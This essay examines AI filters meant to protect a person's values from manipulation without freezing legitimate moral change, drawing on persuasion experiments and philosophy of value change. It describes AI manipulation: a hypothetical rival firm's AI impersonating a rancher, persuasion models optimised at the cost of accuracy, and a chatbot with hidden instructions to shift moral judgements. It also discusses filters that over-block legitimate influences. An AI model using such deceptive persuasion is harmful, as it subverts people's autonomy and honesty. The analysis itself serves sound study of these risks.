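# Protecting a Person's Values from Manipulation Without Blocking Moral Change

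## What a protective filter does and the two mistakes it can make

A protective filter is an AI system that screens the outside influences on a person and blocks, delays, labels or answers those that might damage that person's values. Like a spam or fraud filter, it screens what reaches the recipient, but it is meant to keep out attempts to change what she cares about, such as what she thinks is right, whose suffering she thinks counts and what she would make sacrifices for. *Guardian Angels*, for instance, proposes a language model that imitates a single user's personality, values and preferences. Among other tasks, the model would screen every message for sophisticated attacks, such as propaganda from a network of synthetic media outlets that back one another up.

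A filter's principal is the person or group it serves. Its trainer is the developer, whose data, instructions and ratings determine what the filter treats as suspect. The two are usually different people, and the principal rarely sees the examples the filter learned from.

*Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area* defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions, which is what the filter is supposed to protect. One reader objected that nobody has such control. In this reader's view, people share influence over their beliefs with mentors, peers, advertisers and other sources, and they generally benefit from challenging one another. The objection is sound, and it limits what protection can mean, because removing all outside influence would isolate a person rather than put them in control.

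To sort influences, the filter needs some notion of a bad change. Corruption is a change of values that the principal has good reason to reject, and manipulation is the usual way to bring it about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion distinguished by its method, which is to deliberately subvert honesty, transparency and the target's autonomy. In rational persuasion, the persuader's goals are in the open, and the target changes her mind only if the evidence survives her own scrutiny. Corruption can also happen without a manipulator, as when someone slides into an addiction that nobody designed for her.

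Legitimate change is a change of values, in any direction, that came about in an acceptable way. Philosophers dispute what makes a way acceptable. Moral growth is narrower because it also requires that the new values be better, and there is a further dispute over whether "better" has any neutral meaning. A change can be legitimate without being moral growth, as when a generous man reads widely, thinks for a year under no pressure, and becomes a miser. Freezing, the opposite failure to corruption, happens when a filter keeps its principal's values fixed by removing the influences that could have led to legitimate change. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* combines the two concerns in one requirement, that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones.

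### Why attack may be easier than defence

"Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", a December 2018 post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, describes how an AI might corrupt its user's values by accident. Machine-learning systems behave erratically on inputs unlike those they learned from, and an input that exploits this weakness is called an adversarial example. Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness. An assistant that sincerely searches for whatever its user likes best might in effect be searching for adversarial examples in her values, and find entertainment she cannot stop using or a moral argument that is wrong but overwhelmingly persuasive.

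The other problem, which a protective filter is supposed to solve, is deliberate attack. Dai pictures a world of many AIs, some serving different owners and some serving nobody. Each owner has an incentive to use his AI to shift other people's values in his favour, even when they lose more than he gains.

Dai thinks the attacker has the easier job because his success is easier to measure. To train an AI for a task, a developer needs a way to score its attempts. The attacker can check whether the target now accepts the values he wanted to instil, or has started to act in ways that benefit him. The defender needs an AI that can tell manipulation from useful information or discussion, and nobody knows how to score that. The defender could avoid the need for a score by cutting off all outside contact, but the ban would have to cover other people too, since any of them might be passing on what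 somebody else's AI had told them. Dai rejects this policy because it would do great harm to the person's moral development, as people discover their moral mistakes largely through one another.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built the kind of training procedure that Dai had in mind for the attacker. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations in which people discussed political issues with the language model GPT-4o, so that it could predict how far each reply would move the person's opinion. The persuading AI then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, level with a far larger commercial system. Commercial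 models gained only about 0.6 points. The procedure did not measure whether the shift was good for the person, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved people's attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to have come from how many claims it could make, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same persuasive effect, and the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with people's sense that the other side had made things up.

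These experiments measured attitudes to policy questions, which are shallower than values. Among the people whom the researchers questioned again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A rating given straight after a chat is easy to measure, but a lasting change of values takes months to observe. An attacker who wants to change someone's values permanently therefore faces a slower and more expensive training problem than Dai's argument suggests. Many attackers, though, need only a vote or a signature, and a temporary change of attitude is enough for that.

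It is hard to score how well a defence against manipulation works. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports on an interface that shows users an AI's manipulative tactics while they chat with it. One user may recognise the manipulation and follow the AI's advice anyway, while another never notices it and keeps her own judgement. It is not obvious which of them the interface has protected. The paper separates six outcomes: recognising the manipulation, adjusting trust, limiting the change in belief or behaviour, resisting, making the agent stop, and leaving the conversation. A defence is harder to score than an attack, which has a single measure of success, because it can do well on some of these outcomes and badly on others. Limiting change looks the easiest to measure, but a filter scored on that alone would do best by letting nothing change its principal's mind.

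Still, the asymmetry is weaker when manipulation relies on false statements about the world, because a machine can check those statements and give the defender something to score. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract and look up the claims in every message their persuaders sent. Moral influence is harder to score. A commenter on *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area* doubted that it has any simple counterpart to fact-checking, since morality is itself an unsolved problem. Dai's claim is strongest for moral influence, which a filter for values has to deal with.

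Dai adds that people who have simple values, or think they do, have an advantage over people who are unsure. Someone who sees no need for further moral development can tell his AI to block any message that might change his values, and by his own standards he loses nothing. But a person who suspects she may be mistaken would lose her chance of finding out if she did the same.

### Mara's three correspondents

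In a hypothetical case, Mara owns a meat-packing firm that her father founded. She receives more than she can read, so she asks an assistant to screen it and keep out anyone trying to manipulate her. Three things arrive over one autumn.

One is an unstaged film, shot secretly in Mara's own plant, of cattle still conscious after the stunner has failed. Another is a long letter from an employee who has worked for her for nineteen years. He argues that an animal's fear and pain matter in the way a person's do, and that a livelihood is not a good enough reason to cause them. A third is a friendly correspondence with a retired rancher, who writes about books, his late wife, and how much better he has slept since he sold his herd. The rancher is invented, and his letters come from an AI used by a rival firm that wants to buy Mara's plant cheaply. The AI drafts a dozen versions of each letter and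 sends the one most likely to bring her closer to selling. Very little in the letters is false apart from the writer's identity and purpose.

All three push Mara towards giving up the business.

Suppose the assistant holds back the film because the footage is graphic, the sender plainly wants to change Mara's mind, and people who watch such films come away shaken. But Mara would have learned something true about her own plant and reconsidered what she does for a living. This is a wrongful block, the error of stopping an influence that would have led to legitimate change. Holding back the employee's letter would be the same error, and harder to justify. Now suppose the assistant lets the rancher's letters through because they are courteous, contain no threats and give Mara pleasure. She sells to the rival at a price she would once have refused, for reasons that a machine picked out because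 they worked on her. This is a missed manipulation, the error of letting a corrupting influence through.

A rule that judges an influence only by where it pushes a person's values cannot prevent both mistakes. If the assistant blocks whatever pushes Mara towards giving up the business, it stops the rancher's letters but also the film and the employee's argument. If it allows whatever makes her care more about animals, it lets all three through. Neither rule distinguishes the film from the letters, and a trainer's choice between them will probably depend on whether the trainer considers meat-packing an honest trade or an atrocity.

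### Why reducing one error tends to increase the other

Most filters score each item for how suspicious it looks and block whatever scores above a cut-off, *t*. Let *W(t)*, the rate of wrongful blocks, be the share of legitimate influences that score above *t*, and let *M(t)*, the rate of missed manipulation, be the share of manipulative influences that score at or below *t*. Lowering *t* makes the filter block everything it blocked before and perhaps more, so *M* falls or stays the same and *W* rises or stays the same. Raising *t* does the reverse, so moving the cut-off can't reduce both error rates.

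Suppose Mara's assistant scores the film at 0.7, because it is graphic and openly partisan, the rancher's letters at 0.5 and the employee's argument at 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.6, the assistant makes both mistakes, blocking the film and delivering the letters. A cut-off of 0.4 blocks both, and a cut-off of 0.8 lets both through. No cut-off admits the film and blocks the letters, because the film scores higher. To reduce both mistakes, the trainer needs a score that ranks the letters above the film, and Dai says nobody knows how to build one. A capable attacker will also try to get around any score he can probe. The rival's AI can discard drafts that sound pushy as easily as drafts that fail to persuade, while the employee, who is merely sincere, doesn't screen the argument this way.

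The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects the same trade-off in policy, where measures that limit the harm from manipulation will probably also curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. It lists an experiment with 2,190 participants in which a short conversation with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, an effect that persisted two months later. The researchers had instructed the AI to change people's minds, so a filter that blocked every AI with such instructions would have blocked this one too.

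A filter can make its mistakes less harmful by delaying, labelling or answering an influence instead of blocking it. If the assistant wrongly puts a warning on the film, Mara can still watch it. But she will watch it knowing that her own assistant warned her about it, so the trade-off is milder but remains.

People are also more likely to notice missed manipulation than a wrongful block. If Mara sells too cheaply, she may later learn who wrote the letters and complain to the trainer, though she may never find out. If the filter wrongly blocks a film, she is very unlikely to complain, because she doesn't know the film exists. A trainer who adjusts the filter in response to complaints will therefore hear a little about missed manipulation and almost nothing about wrongful blocks, and will tend to make the filter stricter.

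The film, the employee's argument and the rancher's letters all lead Mara to the same decision, so the assistant cannot use that decision to choose which of them to let through. It could instead consider who sent each one and why, how it influences her, or what she would think of it if she knew the whole story.

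## Why people would want such a filter and how it can freeze their values

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions on policy, but a filter for values would be of little use if conversation could change nothing deeper. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgements. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. Forty-seven gave a third rating about two weeks later.

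In four of the eight rounds the chatbot discussed the act, under hidden instructions to move the rating. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot brought up excuses, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, it dwelt on harm and neglected duties, and at exactly 5 it picked a direction at random. It presented itself as neutral throughout. In the other four rounds a control chatbot made small talk, for instance about cats and dogs. The mean ratings moved as the first chatbot's instructions required:

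| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed for a more lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally convincing and likeable. Teng and colleagues conclude from these ratings alone that people did not notice the influence. But one of the chatbots talked about cats, so "convincing" is unlikely to mean the same thing for both.

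The sample was small, and the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to drift anyway. Someone who gives an act an 8 may have been in a severe mood, and her next rating will on average be closer to her usual view. This is called regression to the mean. The flat average for the small-talk rounds doesn't rule it out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would cancel out.

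Teng and colleagues therefore split the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings in the persuasion rounds did. Regression to the mean is thus a poor explanation of the immediate effect, though the result for leniency only just reached significance (p = 0.045). Two weeks later the high small-talk ratings had also fallen, as regression predicts. Teng and colleagues take the steadiness of the persuaded ratings over the same two weeks as evidence that the effect persisted. But if the small-talk ratings fell towards the persuaded ratings while those held steady, the gap between them shrank. Teng and colleagues did not compare the first and last ratings in both groups, which would settle the matter. They also describe the effect as growing stronger with time, although the second and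 third ratings did not differ significantly.

Nobody discussed the act in the small-talk rounds. Thinking about a case for five minutes might soften an extreme rating no matter who leads the discussion, and a control chatbot that discussed the act without steering would have shown by how much. The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can change a moral judgement on the spot, but weaker evidence that the change lasts or that manipulation was needed to produce it. The chatbot even had hidden instructions to make the final rating better justified and more reflective, and someone who read only the transcripts might take them for a decent ethics tutorial. The conversations are suspect because the chatbot hid its aim and would have argued the opposite side if the participant had started with a different rating.

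### Shelter as room to change

Very rich people already attract skilled manipulators, because studying them is profitable. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, expects this to become true of everyone as AI labour becomes cheap compared with what an ordinary person owns. He imagines a flirtation in which one party follows a plan that an AI spent the equivalent of years preparing.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that people's values need protection even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. He distinguishes between deliberation, in which people work out what they want, learn from one another and settle disagreements, and competition, which includes making money, campaigning, advertising and war. People who have to compete adopt whatever habits and ideologies help them win. If AI speeds up competition, they may end up with values that none of them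 would have chosen. Christiano wants people to have the time, space and safety to change in whatever way they decide.

Halting competition would achieve that, but it would mean stopping economic development as well as war, since either could give someone a lasting advantage. He proposes separating competition from the process of working out what one wants. Alice and Bob each have an AI that competes for them, earning money and keeping them safe, while they think at their own pace. When they know what they want, they direct their AIs to use the accumulated influence to pursue it. On this view, a protective filter is part of what keeps them safe while they think, and its purpose is to let their values change.

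Persuasion complicates this division, as Christiano acknowledges. Alice needs Bob's experience and best arguments to deliberate well, but the same conversation gives Bob a chance to exploit her fears. They could think separately for a long time, but then they would not learn from each other. They could agree not to manipulate each other, but they would need to define what counts as manipulation, and Christiano doubts that there is a clean answer.

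He also worries that a sheltered community would lose the discipline that competition imposes. Communities with bad habits of reasoning now tend to lose out to communities with better ones, but a perfectly sheltered community could keep its errors indefinitely. Wei Dai replies that competition may be the only reason people have deliberated as well as they have. He suggests that the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift as fashions in clothing do. If Dai is right, a shelter could damage the deliberation it was built to protect, even if no manipulators remained inside or outside it.

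### When the evidence never arrives

The simplest way for a filter to freeze values is to keep out the reasons for changing them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that the less confidence a man has in his own judgement, the more he trusts the judgement of "the world", meaning the part of it he meets, such as his party, sect or church. A filter selects which part of the world a person meets. Modest people are not protected from this, because they rely most on the agreement around them, and the filter may have produced it. Mill's remedy is to hear what people of every variety of opinion can say against one's views and conduct. *Medina and Mill on Epistemic Interaction* (Lowry, 2014) opens with the passage in which he proposes this.

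A filter that blocks criticism can also make its principal surer of herself. Suppose Mara, the owner of the meat-packing firm, thinks it as likely as not that something is badly wrong at her plant. If something were wrong, she reckons, there would be a 0.8 chance of a complaint reaching her within a year, and if nothing were wrong there would be no complaint. After a year of silence she should put the probability of a problem at

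(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6.

But if her assistant blocks all such complaints, she would have heard none that year whether or not her plant was in good order, so her estimate should stay at one half. She has to remember the filter and know roughly what it blocks. If she forgets, she will mistake the lack of complaints for evidence that the plant is in good order.

### When stated values narrow attention

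A filter needs some description of the values it protects, and that description can itself do damage. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their fitness trackers. In his account, value capture happens when a simplified version of a person's values, often a number that an institution supplies, comes to dominate her practical reasoning. This can happen with full consent, since people buy the trackers for the motivation.

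Nguyen calls one possible consequence value collapse. In a talk abstract in UBC Philosophy's *Colloquia 2020* (2020), he explains that someone with narrowed values attends to less, and so can miss experiences that might have helped those values evolve. In his lecture summary in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Value Collapse*, he adds that a very clear value makes it seem as though there is nothing left to learn about what matters.

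In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann extends the idea to AI. People never state their values completely at first, so they depend on noticing what they left out. Ammann borrows the term "error metabolism" for this capacity to notice and absorb mistakes. Someone reading job applications may discover halfway through the pile that she wants a quality nobody had listed. An AI that scores applications against the list won't discover it, and the better it does this task, the more thoroughly it ignores whatever the list omits. Similarly, a person whose assistant chose her hobbies and the people she spent time with to suit her existing values would not discover what those values left out.

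Suppose Mara tells her assistant that she wants to keep her father's firm alive, pay people properly and treat animals humanely. The assistant needs a workable test of "humanely" and settles on the inspection record, which is clean. By that test, the film of conscious cattle has no bearing on her values, and it threatens the firm, so the assistant blocks it. Mara still sincerely says that she cares about humane treatment, so a survey of her values would show no change. Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases like this, where a person describes her values in the same words as before but an outside standard determines what satisfies them.

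The evidence for value capture concerns metrics. Nguyen relies on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among applicants to American law schools. Once a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants relied on the rankings instead of doing the soul-searching that the choice used to prompt. A few paragraphs describing a person's own values are less crude than a rank and may not influence her as strongly. Ammann claims only that spelling values out tends to narrow attention, and she allows that people might offset the effect in other ways.

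Nguyen sees no harm in a simple target that stays under the person's control. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether she feels better, and stop counting if she doesn't. This works because she can still feel changes in her body that the tracker doesn't measure. Mara could review her list the same way, but her assistant would already have used that list to screen the experience she was checking it against. She would need some material from outside the filter for her review.

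### When a community stops leaking

In a scenario from 2025, Shlegeris describes how whole communities might freeze their values. He sets aside familiar disasters, such as AIs seizing power or a few people monopolising it, and assumes that everyone shares in the wealth. Today, parents who want to keep their children away from mainstream culture have to vet every book, find other teaching materials and live near families like their own. Outside ideas still get in. The children often end up with weaker credentials and fewer contacts, and they eventually leave home, while the elders who made the rules die.

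AI could remove each of these obstacles. It could write ten thousand gripping novels that suit the community's beliefs, teach university-level calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If nobody has to work, members lose no earnings by staying isolated. If medicine stops ageing, the elders never have to hand over control. Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The AI answers that the members will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it and lose it otherwise, and it designs the defences at his request.

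Many of Shlegeris's friends expect people to choose openness after reflection. He thinks his friends are generalising from themselves. He argues that most people would put a belief central to their identity above any principle about believing what a wiser self would believe. If an AI told a devout man that his faith was unfounded, he would switch to another AI. Yet Shlegeris also thinks that parents in this future will be right to find the outside world dangerous. That danger justifies the filter, but it would also persuade people to leave it on permanently.

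Shlegeris presents the scenario as a possibility worth exploring, and its most extreme form requires several large changes to happen together. If people still have to earn a living among strangers, or still grow old, the community won't be completely closed to change. His main example is an easy case because geology shows that the Earth is far more than ten thousand years old, so a reader can call the community mistaken without judging its values. No comparable test exists for what its members hold sacred. A secular commune that screened out all religious writing would freeze its values in the same way, and its members would probably say that they were keeping out nonsense. In either community, parents choose the filter for their children, to protect values the children have not yet formed.

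### Whether preventing legitimate change is a wrong

A filter could freeze people's values without anyone having done wrong. Most people never come to love poetry, and nobody has wronged them by failing to introduce them to it. Ammann argues that preventing a legitimate change can be blameworthy, though it isn't always. She thinks most people would call a society authoritarian if it systematically or arbitrarily stopped its members from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about, even if it left their existing values untouched.

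Ammann explains the judgement through two ideas of freedom. A person is free in the republican sense when nobody can exercise arbitrary power over her. In the second sense, which Ammann takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a person is free to the extent that she has shaped herself and her own life. Mara chose her assistant and can switch it off, so its screening does not look like arbitrary power. But the trainer decided what the assistant treats as suspect, and Mara can't inspect or contest those decisions, so some arbitrary power remains. Her ability to shape her own life may shrink whether or not anyone has arbitrary power over her.

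Ammann also argues that people would endorse protecting value change if they considered it impartially. Someone who wants to stay able to change her own values should, by Kant's test, want the same for others. People designing a society without knowing their place in it would also want this protection. Ammann takes an inductive argument from Mill that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they are probably wrong about some of it now. They should therefore act on their best current view while preserving the freedom to revise it. Mill used this argument to defend free speech, and later commentators extended it to plans of life. He also thought that silencing criticism does harm even when the criticised opinion is true, because people forget the grounds for an opinion they never have to defend.

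Mill's induction is weaker when applied to values. People who have changed their minds usually think they were wrong before, even if someone manipulated them. A recruit to a cult, for example, will say that he used to be blind. A record of past "errors" therefore can't establish that changes in values tend to be improvements. It does give a person reason to doubt that her present values are final, and so reason not to let a filter make them permanent, but it doesn't establish which influences the filter should admit.

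### The objection from fixed basic values

One reader of Ammann's posts objected that a person should not want her basic values, the things she wants for their own sake, to change at all. On this view, what Ammann calls value change is only change in instrumental values, which are preferences about how to get those things. For example, views about how to organise society should develop, but under deeper values that do not change. If the reader is right, a filter could block every change to basic values and allow all other changes, and freezing the basic values would not be a fault.

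Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, gives the objection some support. Let *U(x)* be how good an option *x* is by a person's present basic values. Suppose that *a* is the best of her later options by those values, and that she would choose *b* if her values changed. Then *U(a)* ≥ *U(b)*. By her present values, the change can't lead her to a better choice and may lead her to a worse one.

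Ammann's case against the objection begins with the claim that human values are malleable, which the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* also makes. People have limited minds and keep encountering things they had never considered, and it is hard to believe that they already held a hidden value about each one. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace, and nothing in the child determines which.

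She also thinks the appeal to deeper values is too easy. If a man comes to love poetry, one can always say he wanted pleasure all along and found a new source of it. One could say the same if he had taken up jazz, or nothing, so the explanation can't predict any of his choices. The inequality is sound, but it applies only to someone whose basic values are complete and settled. If part of what Mara wants is to treat animals as they deserve, whatever that turns out to be, then *U* already gives weight to learning more about it, and closing her mind would be a loss by her present values.

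The reader who raised the objection concedes that real people are confused about their values and can't reliably tell which ones are basic. A filter built on that distinction would have to decide for them. Mara cares little about what cattle feel. If that indifference is basic, the employee's letter about animal pain is an attack on her values. If it rests on a belief that cattle barely suffer, the letter corrects a mistake, and blocking it works against what she really wants. Mara may not know which is true, so the assistant would fall back on whatever its trainer assumed.

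### How much bad deliberation could cost

Dai asked what share of the future's potential value people will lose by deliberating badly, including cases where someone talks them into bad ideas and they then have their AIs lock those ideas in. He thought the loss could easily exceed half. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competitive pressure might halve the first loss but would do little about the second.

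Neither man derived his figure from anything, and both figures are best read as statements of how worried each man was. Christiano saw little evidence for the widespread, permanent backsliding Dai feared. Dai replied that he had no direct evidence it would be permanent, but that he was watching it happen, and he pointed to people close to him whose reasoning had deteriorated badly. The figures also combine the two errors a filter must trade off, because the person in Dai's example is first manipulated and then frozen, so someone who accepted either figure would still not know whether to make a filter stricter or looser.

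Christiano attributes most of his first 10% to people's ability to lock in a poor view. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI will make possible, though he admits this is paternalistic. Mara would make such a commitment if she told her assistant to keep blocking even if she later asked it to stop.

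## Judging a change of values by how it came about

Nora Ammann proposes judging a change of values by how it happened rather than where it led. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures rather than the merits of its decisions. An elected government can be legitimate and still pass foolish laws. Ammann leaves out the outcome because a change of values also changes the standard for judging it. A person may approve of their new values by the new standard but reject them by the old one, and it is unclear which judgment should count.

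Ammann judges a change of values by how far the person determined it themselves and how far they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it while it was happening. Both are matters of degree, and she allows for grey areas. She offers this criterion as a starting point rather than a complete account.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Jazz bores Daniel, but a friend of his loves it, and he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, free to give up at any point, and eventually he loves the music as she does.

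Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. She may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermine her ability to steer what is happening to her. Ammann counts Daniel's change as largely legitimate and Elsa's as largely illegitimate. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it.

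The two cases show that the process matters, but they don't rule out that the outcome matters too. If Daniel had worked as patiently at learning to enjoy cruelty, fewer people would call the change unproblematic. The line between a cult and other groups is also less sharp than the example suggests. One of Ammann's readers pointed out that people take on the values of almost any group they join, at first by pretending and later sincerely, and that this is usually fine.

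Finley has no opinion about jazz. A video platform's recommender system keeps showing Finley clips about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley had no inkling that jazz was worth pursuing, so the videos set the direction of the change. The company designs its system mainly to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to stop and think. But nobody treated Finley anything like the way the cult treated Elsa, and Finley could have closed the app.

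The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit would call what happens to Finley drifting, which she distinguished from opting and converting. People opt when they face a momentous change and take it up as their own, convert when coercion moves them to a new outlook, and drift when inertia or circumstance carries them along. Like Ammann's criterion, the distinction concerns how someone enters a future, not how good that future is, so someone may be happy in a life she drifted into. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Ji worries that AI systems can move people towards drift while they still appear to be choosing, because they see many options, feel no force and accept the path that the system ranked first.

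Finley's case matters more for a filter than Elsa's, because far more people use recommender systems than join cults, but Ammann's criterion gives no threshold for it. The filter also has to act before the process is finished, when it may be hard to tell Daniel's friend from Elsa's cult, since both might begin with an invitation to hear some music.

### Acting on a value one only partly grasps

To explain what Daniel does, Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between two ways of changing oneself. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard illustrates them from her own life. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary and decided that refusing their food made her a bad guest. Because she already valued hospitality, she started eating meat and tried to enjoy it. Callard calls this self-cultivation, in which a person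 decides what to change based on a value she already holds.

Her decision to study classics was different. As a college senior, she could have said only that she hoped for "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and she gradually began to see what was valuable in classics. Callard uses the term "aspiration" for the work of acquiring a value one does not yet have.

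An aspirant knows that her appreciation of something is defective and wants to improve it. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls her reason for acting "proleptic". Part of the reason appeals to her now, and she will fully understand the other part only once she has changed. Daniel might go to a concert partly for his friend's company and partly for something in the music that he cannot yet appreciate.

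Callard argues that nobody could derive such a reason from the aspirant's present desires, however carefully they reasoned. A filter that admitted only what serves a person's existing values would therefore allow self-cultivation and block aspiration. It would let Callard's relatives persuade her to eat meat by appealing to her hospitality, but it would block the influence of the classics department.

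There is an old puzzle about whether aspiration is possible. If a new value follows from the old ones, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, acquiring it seems not to be the person's own doing. Callard answers in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) that the standard lies with the self the aspirant looks up to and is trying to become. Parents, teachers and lovers can help, as long as they assist her work instead of replacing it, so a change can be self-determined even when others contribute to it.

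Callard also distinguishes changes people make from changes they merely undergo. A man who stops eating meat because he thinks it unethical has changed himself, since he is responding to what he takes to be a reason for being in the new condition. A man who stops because the shops have run out has not. This distinction gives Ammann's idea of self-determination some of the detail it needed, although Callard leaves open harder cases, such as a man who gives up meat out of growing distaste.

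But Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, and she holds that her distinction between aspiration and self-cultivation makes sense only for such changes. Her chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility* gives the example of a gangster. Nobody can aspire, in her sense, to be a gangster, because that life has no value to discover. Anyone training a filter to protect aspiration in this sense would have to rely on their own opinions about which ways of life have value. Ammann could require only that the person believes there is something to learn. Then a sincere apprentice gangster would pass along with Daniel, and any criterion that ignores the direction of a change would have the same result.

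### Choices nobody can make with full information

A stricter criterion might require people to know in advance what a change will be like. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests this would rule out many of the changes in ordinary life. In *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and recommend it, but they tell her that no human can understand what it is like. She can't easily use their enthusiasm as evidence, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

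A transformative experience, as Paul defines it, teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences. Tasting durian for the first time does only the first. Someone who has never eaten durian can't choose between it and pineapple by taste. To calculate expected utility, she would need a value for every possible outcome, and she has none for the taste of durian. Paul thinks the same difficulty arises, with far more at stake, in deciding whether to have a first child or, for someone who has never heard, whether to get a cochlear implant. She advises people to decide whether they want to discover who they will become.

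Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people know about a transformative experience beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. It also describes a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. A person can rationally look inside without knowing what it will be like. These objections weaken Paul's claim about rationality, but they don't show that people have full information before they choose. A filter that required full information would have to discourage people from having children.

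The ability to change course is a more realistic requirement. Ullmann-Margalit recommends approaching big decisions in small, reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. But parenthood can't be undone, and some changes are worth making only if one can't turn back halfway. A reader raised this problem with Ammann, comparing such a change to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop in the middle. She found the example forceful and accepted that her criterion would reject some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process behind the button somehow respected each person's self-determination. She accepts this because she fears much worse results if people give up on legitimacy.

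### Learning where a value came from

Ammann's criterion looks at how much control a person had during a change. The philosopher John Christman instead considers how she would react on learning its history. In Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the starting point is that nobody creates herself from nothing, so the task is to say which influences leave a person's values her own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

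- she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
- her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman's later version, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, relies on alienation. A person is alienated from a trait if she feels it as an outside constraint and wants to reject and resist it. Suppose a woman is devoted to a revolutionary movement only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. A man who thinks his parents were too strict may still accept the character he ended up with. The test concerns his attitude to the trait in light of its history, so he can dislike the history and still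 pass.

Christman's test covers a weakness in Ammann's second condition. Mara seemed to have control because she could have stopped reading the rancher's letters at any time, but she didn't know they were part of a scheme. If learning who wrote them would make her disown her new wish to sell, the change fails Christman's test, even if it was pleasant and gradual.

A thorough enough manipulator could get his victim to approve of the manipulation when she discovers it. Christman therefore excludes reflection distorted by drugs, intimidation or a very restrictive education. Somebody must then decide which schools are too restrictive, and a devout parent and a secular one will disagree about that.

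Alienation can also be a poor guide to what belongs to a person. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that someone can be alienated from something that is authentically hers, and that theories of autonomy based on endorsement have difficulty with such people. Callard's aspirants are also a difficult case, because they neither identify with the outlook they are trying to acquire nor feel alienated from it. Halfway through his weeks of listening, Daniel might therefore give no clear answer. A filter would also have to predict an answer that its principal has not given.

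### Changes that nobody chose

Daniel changed by listening patiently, which is unusual. People often change for the better after a shock, a loss or something shameful they have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Cashman and Cushman suggesting that moral failure can teach valuable lessons, even though nobody would want to fail on purpose.

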